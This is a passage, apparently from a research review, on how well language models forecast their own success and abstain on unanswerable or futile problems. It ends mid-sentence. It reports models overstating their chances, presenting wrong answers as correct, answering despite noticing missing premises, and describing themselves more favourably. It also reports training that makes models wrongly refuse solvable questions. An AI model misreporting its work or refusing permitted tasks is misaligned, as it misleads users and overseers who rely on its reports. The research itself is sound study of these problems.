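In the second experiment, each model received a series of nine contracts. Each contract offered $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code, and the model estimated its chance of success before accepting or declining. The model could see earlier contracts and their outcomes, and the prompt instructed it to treat past failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence.

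Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Their 512 series covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so exactly half the contracts were worth accepting. A model's profit therefore depends on the difference between two acceptance rates:

average profit per contract = (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted) / 2

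A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts every contract, or a random half of them, earns nothing.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth, and its profit rose, although its AUROC didn't improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, although their discrimination improved only slightly. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even though it could complete only half of the tasks.

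The models' choices were nearly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. A risk-neutral model that gives itself an 80% chance on every contract should accept them all, because it expects to earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 60 cents on each. With half the tasks unsolvable, it breaks even. If only 30% were solvable, it would lose 40 cents per contract.

To test for this kind of rationality, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money the model had made so far, and looked for the stated confidence that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. For every model, such a cut-off predicted nearly all the decisions. The cut-offs also implied that the models were risk-averse. For example, a model that weighs losing a dollar three times as heavily as gaining one should accept only when its chance of success is above 75%.

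Risk aversion explains why some models cut their acceptances far more than their stated confidence. Suppose a model has a cut-off of 75%, and it can solve 70% of the tasks that look easier to it and 30% of those that look harder. After some failures, it lowers every estimate by ten points:

| | Estimate for easier-looking half | Estimate for harder-looking half | Average estimate | Contracts accepted | Profit per contract |
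|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 80% | 85% | 100% | $0.00 |
| After | 80% | 70% | 75% | 50% | $0.20 |

The model is still 25 points overconfident, and its AUROC is 0.7 in both rows. It earns more because some of the lower estimates are above its cut-off and others are below it, so its decisions now reflect a distinction that its estimates already made.

A high cut-off could also result from inflated confidence numbers. A model that gives 75% whenever it acts as if its chance of success were 50% would make the same choices as a risk-averse model that gives the probability it acts on. Barkan and colleagues infer each model's attitude to risk from its stated confidence, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

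### Estimates during longer tasks

A model that starts out too optimistic might correct itself as it works on the task. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one that had a technical fault. A model could make up to 70 tool calls on each task, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work.

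All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made it better at separating successes from failures, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps their AUROC had fallen below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models got better at separating successes from failures as they worked. For only four of the ten models were the final estimates significantly better at this than the first.

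Four of the models used hidden reasoning this time, but they did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning made models' confidence in their answers to factual questions more accurate, but an agent partway through a software repair has to judge unfinished work against tests it can't see.

Later models had the same problem on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt.

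| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code didn't improve the model's predictions and may have made them worse, though with 100 tasks the differences in AUROC are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the model from what made the task hard. In one case where the repair failed, the copy that saw only the task correctly identified the main risk and gave a 45% chance of success, while the copy that saw the repair gave 82%.

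Opus 4.5's confidence fell during these attempts, whereas the Sonnet models' had risen. Its average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. The drop was about as large on tasks it went on to solve as on those it failed. The difference from the Sonnet models may come from who was judging, since half-finished work probably looks worse to a fresh copy of the model than to the agent that knows what it plans to do next.

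### Terminal tasks and open conjectures

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three recent open models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B have about 9 billion each. Each model saw only the task description and gave five estimates of its chance of success, which the researchers averaged. They measured actual success from up to 32 attempts per task, on the 100 tasks of TBLite and the 89 harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each prediction below is the reported success rate plus the reported gap.

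| Model | Benchmark | Actual success | Predicted success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

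All three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark by nearly as much as their success fell. They evidently detected some of the added difficulty, but their predictions were too high on both benchmarks.

Within a benchmark, the estimates were less useful. On TBLite, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and about 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three models would have scored better by predicting their own average success rate for every task, which would have given 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. An estimate can also poorly reflect the ability of the model that gives it. On one task in the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

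Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training, so comparing the two might reveal something about filtering. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning on 13,565 synthetic terminal tasks, without adding an imitation stage first. They used a variant of GRPO with 32 attempts per group and dropped every group whose attempts all received the same reward. In about 40% of groups, every attempt failed.

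After this extra training, Tmax-9B is much less overconfident than the model it started from, but most of the improvement comes from solving more tasks. On TBLite, the gap between its predicted and actual success is 16 points smaller, with 13 points from higher success and 3 from lower predictions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the split is 10 and 7. The reward never scored the model's stated estimates. The result shows that reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't have to widen the gap, but it is very weak evidence about filtering, because failed attempts in the mixed groups still counted and nobody trained a matching model on the successful attempts alone.

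A much stronger model was badly overconfident about research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average but resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas predicting 10.3% every time would have scored about 0.09.

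The model probably looks more overconfident here than it is in general because of how it chose the conjectures. If its estimates were right on average across all open problems but often far off individually, it would have overestimated many of the problems it rated highest. Still, anyone who lets a model choose its own research problems will face the same selection effect.

### Knowing what is hard and knowing one's own weaknesses

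A model can predict many of its failures without knowing anything about itself, because tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for others. Models could do well in the contract experiment with this general knowledge, because every model had solved all the solvable tasks and failed all the unsolvable ones. A test of self-knowledge has to compare a model's predictions about itself with predictions about other models.

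In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including tests of accuracy, flattery, lying under pressure and breaking rules. Each evaluation measured how often a model did something under different conditions, such as in different exam subjects. Blandfort and Pawar then calculated the correlation between the rates each model predicted and its actual rates.

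Given only a description of the situation, the models' predictions of their own behaviour barely correlated with what they did (0.04 on average). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But its answers about how "capable AI agents in general" would respond to the same questions predicted its own behaviour about as well (0.28). The average of what other models said about themselves reached 0.35, though part of that advantage may come from averaging, which cancels out noise. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves.

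Models mostly made more favourable predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. They predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description. They also predicted higher rates for themselves on the accuracy evaluation, where a high rate is good.

That accuracy evaluation matters most for predicting failure, but it is a poor test of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation between subjects was specific to a model, because models largely do badly on the same subjects. Other models' actual results predicted a model's accuracy with a correlation of 0.83, while its own predictions reached 0.43 even when it had seen the questions. The models therefore lacked a good deal of general knowledge about which subjects are hard for AI, whatever they knew about themselves.

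*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) examines the confidence of 20 frontier models on six benchmarks of knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code. Most of the differences in confidence came from a few judgements of difficulty that the models shared and from each model's threshold for declaring itself confident. Knowledge specific to one model accounted for very little of the difference.

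### Would success-only training produce this pattern?

These studies found that models rank tasks by difficulty in a roughly sensible order, overestimate their chances of success, and know little about their own particular weaknesses. We would expect this from a model that learned about difficulty from ordinary text but never saw its own failures.

However, none of these studies varied the training data, and other causes would produce the same pattern. Training that rewards only correct work doesn't reward accurate forecasts, even if the data include every failure. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in pretraining or preference training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. On that view, restoring failed attempts to the data wouldn't be enough unless the model were also trained to predict them. Preference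 training might also teach models to sound confident regardless of what they know.

The contract experiment gives another reason for doubt. GPT-4.1 was shown its own failures and told to learn from them, but it hardly changed its estimates. Reading about nine contracts is very different from training on thousands of failures, but the result shows that a model can have evidence of failure and not use it.

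### Difficulty in a model's activations

After training only on solved problems, a model's activations may still contain information about its coming failures that its stated estimates leave out. To look for it, researchers train a probe, usually a linear classifier, on activations recorded after the model has read a task but before it writes anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for such a probe on new programming tasks, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based on prompt length.

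Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used probes on a model's activations to predict how hard problems from an American school mathematics competition were for students and for the model itself. Predictions of student difficulty had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the actual values, while predictions of the model's own pass rate had a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Like the stated estimates, the activations reflected general difficulty better than the model's own chances, but they still contained information about those chances.

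More reasoning made that information harder to find. In GPT-OSS-20B, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy on a set of mathematics benchmarks from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A classifier given only the words of the problems also got worse, from 0.68 to 0.58, so part of the probe's fall has nothing to do with the model's activations. The few failures that remained were probably harder to predict from any source. A more flexible, non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, though it did very badly at predicting pass rates on the competition problems.

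One of the tested models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had learned by imitating DeepSeek's rejection-sampled examples. On programming problems, a probe predicted the model's success with an AUROC of 0.81. But a classifier using only the words of the problems did about as well, so the probe's result is not good evidence that a model trained only on successes retains knowledge of its failures.

In an earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, two of the same researchers, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. During training, a probe for how difficult humans find problems became more accurate, while a probe for difficulty based on language models' results became less accurate. GRPO may have eroded the model's knowledge of which problems are hard for AI. Alternatively, the difficulty labels may have gone out of date, because an improving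 model starts to solve problems that earlier models found hard.

All of these probes learned from labelled failures, which rejection sampling deletes. A probe may therefore combine clues, such as a problem's topic, that the model itself never combines into an estimate. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) avoids this problem with one measure that comes from the model's own output, without an extra classifier. It tested models on finding a word, and before each attempt asked whether they would know it. The measure, which was the probability a model gave to the token "Yes", predicted success better than chance. So did a probe, but the rating the model wrote out did not reliably do so. In this case, the model had a usable estimate that its written answer did not convey.

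Post-training may help to create this gap. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on information about who wrote a text. Probes trained on the base model still worked on the post-trained model at the positions where it read the text, but they worked less well at the position where it formed its answer. In some models, the information at that position had also degraded. Nobody has run the same comparison for a model's chances of success.

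If a model's internal estimate of its accuracy doesn't affect its stated confidence, it may not affect its decisions either. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would give or withhold its answer than whether the answer was right. The paper also reports that Miao and Ungar found that the direction in a model's activations that predicts accuracy is nearly unrelated to the one behind its stated confidence. They used this finding to adjust the activations and bring stated confidence and accuracy closer together. Other researchers train models to state their chances of success before answering. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this training may change the ability being assessed.

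## Do models recognise questions that cannot be answered?

One model may solve a hard problem that another can't, so a model needs some self-knowledge to predict whether it will fail. If a question is unanswerable, for example because a premise is missing, every model should point out that it has no determinate answer. Researchers can also include such questions in the training data or leave them out, which makes them the nearest thing to a direct test of what happens when developers drop unsolvable problems.

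If every training problem has an answer, "I don't know" is never the right response, and under the usual right-or-wrong reward a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. Training on such problems should therefore make models less likely to abstain.

### Training on solvable problems alone

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on 40,307 competition mathematics problems. They held back 300 and used the rest to train four small open models with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

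OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote problems from the collection to make them unanswerable. It could delete a key fact, blur one, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentioned, or remove the question. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The solver gets the average of the remaining numbers and has to find the erased one. Without the words "starting with 1", many answers are possible. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

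All four models refused less often after the standard training, on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On word problems that people had made unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 0.30 to 0.08. Eight of the twelve final rates were 0.01 or lower. The rates could not fall far, though, because the models' average refusal rates started between 0 and about 0.2.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training, but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable variants and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. The table shows refusal rates after the standard training and after the modified training.

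| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Generated mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

The three larger models changed substantially, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved on mathematics. It needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in training, and its average refusal rate reached about 0.9 when that share was 30%. Larger shares can reduce accuracy on answerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on these fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 when half the training problems were replaced with unanswerable ones.

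At 10%, accuracy on most answerable benchmarks fell by five points or less. The exception was a contest set of 40 problems, where the four models lost between 3 and 10 points. Each problem is worth 2.5 points, so the largest loss amounts to about four problems, though averaging over eight runs makes the estimate steadier. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the generated variants and found that about 13% of o3-mini's were faulty, though they agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. Training on any faulty variants that still had an answer would have taught the models to refuse solvable problems.

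Shi and colleagues tested no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to refuse every question outside mathematics would have scored 1.00. This weakens the factual results as evidence that the models learned something general, though they look like the best evidence of it because the training contained only mathematics.

The learned caution may also depend on the instruction that came with every question. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with a similar instruction in half of its prompts. When the test prompts did not include the instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

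Shi and colleagues changed the reward as well as the data. If they had added unanswerable problems but kept a checker that rewards only a matching answer, every attempt at those problems would have scored zero, and the models would have learned almost nothing from them. Adding unanswerable problems helps only if the reward gives credit for the right response to them.

### A second test with mixed results

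In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the data and part of the reward separately. Most of their problems were puzzles, such as mazes and number games, for which a program can prove that no solution exists, so the labels are more reliable than o3-mini's. The rest were competition problems into which a language model had inserted a contradiction. In some runs, a model lost half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable.

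| Model | Training | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 43.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Solvable problems only | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both kinds | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6% | 81.5% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 15.9% | 34.6% |
| Llama3-8B | Solvable problems only | 39.6% | 4.1% |
| Llama3-8B | Both kinds, with penalty | 40.1% | 46.3% |

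Training on solvable problems alone nearly eliminated Llama3-8B's detection of unsolvable ones, as the hallucination-tax study would predict, but improved Qwen3-4B's. The improvement makes some sense for puzzles, because the search that finds a path through a maze will also show when there isn't one. But Llama3-8B also got much better at solving the puzzles, so a model can improve at a task while becoming less likely to say that it is impossible. Both models did better when the training data included unsolvable problems.

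The penalty's effect varied greatly with the training data. When Qwen3-1.7B trained only on solvable problems, adding the penalty cut detection from 68.8% to 4.2%. Both runs used the same problems, so the reward caused the drop. When the data included unsolvable problems, the same penalty lowered detection by only 3.3 points in the larger Qwen3-4B. The harm from removing unsolvable problems can therefore depend on how the reward treats a refusal.

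Stronger models also missed contradictions in competition mathematics. Gemini 3, since superseded, solved 95% of the original problems but flagged only 21% of the contradictory ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 85% and flagged 40%. Both were far better at detecting unsolvable puzzles, so a high detection rate on one kind of unsolvable problem is weak evidence of a high rate on another.

### Which stage of training reduces abstention?

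*AbstentionBench* by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) is the largest comparison of training stages, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions drawn from 20 datasets. Some questions lack a premise, while others rest on a false assumption, depend on opinion, or concern something nobody knows. The main score, abstention recall, is the share of these questions that the model does not answer directly. A small language model scored the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

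Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version from every stage of post-training. The preference-training stage used DPO.

| Stage | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Imitation | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Preference training | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
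| RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

RLVR lowered abstention by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a clear-cut reward for correctness makes a model worse at handling uncertainty. The drops are consistent with this, but they are tiny compared with the gains from preference training. Tülu's training data also included examples from one of the benchmark's datasets, so some of the earlier gains may come from that overlap.

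On questions with missing context, the 8B model's recall fell sharply at the imitation stage. The averages don't show this drop, but it is more relevant to filtering than they are. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that open post-training datasets contain few questions with missing context. If so, the shortage had already lowered the model's recall before any checker scored an answer.

Scores fell most for two models trained to imitate reasoning traces. s1.1 scored 0.43, compared with 0.71 for the Qwen model it started from, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 0.46, compared with 0.66 for the corresponding Llama chat model. Both were more accurate on answerable questions than the models they came from. R1-Distill learned from DeepSeek's rejection-sampled data, so its result fits the filtering hypothesis. But imitation also taught both models to reason at length and finish with an answer, which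 could also explain the drops. The test may also have pushed the models towards answering rather than objecting to the question, because it cut off reasoning after 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, then inserted the words "Final Answer".

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 0.66, about the same as ordinary chat models. So reasoning training doesn't have to produce the drops seen in s1.1 and R1-Distill, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to explain the difference.

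*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison with results in the same direction. It paired reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions, the ordinary chat models. The models were tested on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 school mathematics questions, about half of which lacked a necessary number. The prompt said that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was.

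The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, mostly because of four of the six pairs, while the reasoning models were better at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this reversal to reasoning training. Part of it could arise because reasoning models answer more questions correctly, even if they abstain just as well as the instruction-tuned models. The two versions of a model may also differ in other parts of their post-training.

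The researchers also gave people a small set of similar questions and analysed data from 83 participants. People identified unanswerable questions more reliably than the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models tended to write more on unanswerable questions, even though they typically noted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

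### Is detection lost or overridden?

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have missed the flaw, or noticed it and answered anyway. Qwen3-4B noticed the flaw but still answered when asked to calculate the cost of six weeks of physical therapy at $125 an hour. In its reasoning, it wrote that the problem didn't give the number or length of the sessions, and concluded that there wasn't enough information. It then wrote that the answer was probably supposed to be a number, assumed one hour a week, and answered $750.

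*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models recognised that information was missing and whether they abstained. The researchers used a language model to check each reasoning trace for signs of recognition, then compared the result with the final answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised the problem in 45% of cases but abstained in only 19%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 53% and 21%. Both models missed about half the flaws, and when they found one, they still answered about 60% of the time.

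In a later study, *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), Li and Gu looked for the smallest change that would make a model act on the flaws it noticed in a question. They tested Qwen3 models on 404 unanswerable and 340 solvable questions. Without special instructions, Qwen3-4B handled 47.0% of the unanswerable questions correctly. A two-sentence instruction to answer if the given information was sufficient, and otherwise to abstain, raised this to 74.8%. The instruction didn't hint at what any question was missing, so the model must already have been able to spot many of the flaws.

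Li and Gu then trained the model to behave as if it had the instruction even when it didn't. They used one problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the price per minute after the first 16 minutes, but not before. The training worked as follows:

1. The model, called the student, makes 32 attempts at the problem without the instruction.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the same attempts with the instruction in its prompt.
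3. At every token, the training compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats with new attempts.

This is self-distillation, because the teacher is the same model with a different prompt. It needs no answer key and no label saying that the problem is unanswerable. The loss at each token is the reverse KL divergence:

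loss = sum over possible next tokens of student probability × ln(student probability / teacher probability)

Suppose the student gives 80% probability to a token that begins an assumption and 20% to one that begins an abstention, while the teacher gives them 30% and 70%. The loss at that token is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53. Where the two agree, the loss is zero. On the payphone problem, the average loss before training was only 0.04 per token, so the instruction made little difference at most points in the reasoning.

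After ten updates, Qwen3-4B handled 86.1% of the unanswerable questions correctly without the instruction. With the same method, one pass through 1,120 mixed problems reached only 76.7%. Li and Gu think the solvable problems in the mixed set dilute the training because the student and teacher already agree on them. An 8-billion-parameter model improved almost as much, from 47.8% to 85.9%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 53.5% to 64.1%, a smaller gain than it got from the instruction alone.

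To check whether the missing premise mattered, Li and Gu repeated the training with the opening price restored. After ten updates on this solvable problem, which was worded almost identically, Qwen3-4B scored 45.8%, slightly below where it started. This result didn't hold for every solvable problem, since training on a different arithmetic one raised the score to 60.9%. But five short prompts with no mathematics, each asking for a conclusion from unstated information, raised it to 76.7% on average.

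Two supposedly unanswerable problems produced almost no improvement. Li and Gu describe them as intricate puzzles on which even the teacher hesitated to abstain, but a simpler explanation is that both have answers. One concerns a triangle with angles in the ratio 1:2:3, whose largest angle must be 90 degrees. The other asks for the smallest number of coins that meets certain conditions, which is 155. Some test questions come from the same collection, so some answers counted as failures in the test may be correct.

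### What the training changed

Together, the two studies show how much each step improved. Gu and colleagues used GRPO to train their models on a mixture of answerable and missing-premise problems, rewarding them for abstaining when a premise was missing. Li and Gu used the payphone problem. The last two columns show how often a model abstained once its reasoning had recognised the flaw.

| Model | Flaw recognised, before | Flaw recognised, after | Held back, before | Held back, after |
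|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45% | 65% | 41% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 53% | 69% | 40% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78% | 88% | 57% | 96% |

Before training, all three models were worse at acting on a flaw than at recognising one, and acting on flaws improved more with training. Qwen3-4B originally recognised 316 flaws but still gave unsupported answers in 135 of those cases. After training, it recognised 356 and gave unsupported answers in 16. The 135 cases made up about 63% of its failures before training. In the two models that Gu and colleagues tested, only a third to two fifths of the failures came after the model had recognised the flaw. The studies used different questions and judges, which may explain part of the difference, but answering despite recognising a flaw can't account for every failure.

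A reasoning trace may also leave out information that the model has. Li and Gu trained probes on Qwen3-4B's activations near the end of its reasoning to separate solvable from unanswerable questions. On new questions, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.957 in the original model. Without retraining, they scored 0.955 in the model after self-distillation, so the information they used had hardly changed even though the model's behaviour had changed a great deal.

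The probe result is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because the probe was tested on only 84 questions. By the end of its reasoning, a model has often written that a premise is missing, so a probe may partly be detecting that stated conclusion. Questions with a deleted sentence can also sound incomplete, and a probe could detect this even if the model doesn't understand which fact is missing. The effect of the two-sentence instruction is better evidence because it shows the model using the information to decide whether to answer.

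Self-distillation also seems to have made the model more cautious in general. The student abstained more than its teacher on both solvable and unanswerable questions. It wrongly declined 3.2% of the solvable questions, compared with none before training and 0.6% for the original model with the instruction. Its accuracy on solvable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. One would expect these results if training had lowered the amount of doubt needed to abstain without much improving the model's ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

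The changes to the weights fit this account. Li and Gu compared the first update from the payphone problem with the update that other unanswerable questions would have produced. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The payphone update's similarity to an update for solving problems was only 0.05. Training on one example could therefore affect many unanswerable questions without much change to how the model solves answerable ones.

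The evidence suggests that these models can still detect missing premises but have become worse at acting on what they detect. It is less clear whether training on solvable problems caused this, because Li and Gu started with finished reasoning models and nobody has measured both steps before and after ordinary reasoning training. The closest work is by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their traces than in their final answers, even though they abstained less than their chat counterparts.

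This also suggests that developers may need to restore only a few unanswerable problems to the data. If models had lost the ability to notice missing premises, they would probably need many varied examples to relearn it. Ten updates on one problem can hardly teach a model to find missing information in history and graduate physics, but they can make it more likely to act on the gaps it finds.

### Why hard but solvable problems are different

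A model can detect a missing premise from the question itself, by listing the quantities it needs and checking which are given, without attempting a full solution. A problem beyond the model's capability may be complete and clearly written, with nothing in it to show that this particular model will fail, so the model has to estimate its own pass rate to recognise it. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted pass rates only moderately well, even with labelled failures to learn from, so training may have much less existing knowledge to bring out here than it does for missing premises.

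Li and Gu's method depends on that knowledge. Their teacher abstains when a question lacks information, but it should still answer a hard problem that includes all its premises. To cover such problems, self-distillation would need a different instruction, perhaps to abstain when likely to fail, and a teacher that could follow it accurately, because an overconfident teacher would pass its overconfidence on to the student.

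Teaching a model to abstain on unanswerable questions can also make it mistake hard questions for unanswerable ones. Li and Gu report that longer training on a single example gradually increased wrong refusals on difficult graduate-level science questions, where a model can mistake its own lack of knowledge for missing information in the question. Peng and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving their models separate responses for "unsolvable" and "beyond my capabilities", with separate rewards. A model needs that distinction to tell a user whether to supply a missing fact or seek help elsewhere. To give up on a solvable problem, it also needs evidence that its own attempts are not making progress.

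## Do models notice when a line of reasoning cannot succeed?

A model working on a hard problem sometimes has to abandon an approach, and sometimes has to abandon the problem. Both require the model to notice that it isn't making progress. But RLVR can reward only abandoning an approach, because the model can still reach the right answer only if it keeps working on the problem.

### Number puzzles of increasing difficulty

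Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested whether models give up on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a set of numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. They controlled the difficulty by supplying between three and eight numbers. One eight-number puzzle asks for 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44, and it has a solution:

(65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) = 155 − 4 = 151

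Checking this takes a minute, but finding it means searching a huge number of combinations.

Guan and colleagues gave the puzzles to five open models. With an ordinary prompt, only DeepSeek-V3.2 ever refused, and it did so less than 1% of the time, although Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles wrong. When told to admit defeat on puzzles beyond their ability, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B refused more often, but gpt-oss-120b still never did. Even then, models went ahead with more than 80% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles.

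The failures followed three patterns:

| Pattern | What the model does | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specious reasoning | Presents a wrong expression as correct | 57% to 68%, depending on difficulty |
| Endless generation | Keeps trying new combinations without concluding | 30% to 40% |
| Degenerate repetition | Repeats the same steps | 13%, falling to 2% on harder puzzles |

In one case of specious reasoning, the target was 17 and the model's answer was (67 − (8 × 6 + 12/6)) + ((74 − 74) × (88 − 10)). This equals 17 but uses 6 twice, when only one 6 was available. The model's number-by-number check counted 6 as used once.

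Guan and colleagues compared excessive persistence with excessive caution in Qwen3-32B by sampling several responses to each puzzle and counting a puzzle as solvable if the model was right more than half the time. The model answered a puzzle it couldn't solve in 20% of cases and refused one it could solve in 3.4%. On the hardest puzzles, it refused only about 30% of those it couldn't solve, and about 10% of those it could.

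Guan and colleagues describe the 20% as overconfidence, although they measured the model's behavior rather than its confidence. Some of these attempts were also reasonable, because a puzzle that the model solves 40% of the time counts as unsolvable here but is still worth attempting unless a wrong answer does real harm.

### Training a model to give up

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Guan and colleagues' method, called capability-aligned reinforcement learning (CaRL), changes both the reward and the attempts that the model learns from:

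1. The model makes 16 attempts at a puzzle. A correct answer earns +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1.
2. For each wrong attempt, the method makes a copy that keeps the reasoning but replaces the final answer with an apology for not solving the problem.
3. The model completes the copy with a short summary of what it tried. The copy earns 0, like any other refusal.
4. GRPO scores every attempt, original or rewritten, against the enlarged group.

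These rewards put the threshold for answering at 50%, and the rewritten attempts build it into GRPO, as the advantages for a group of 16 show:

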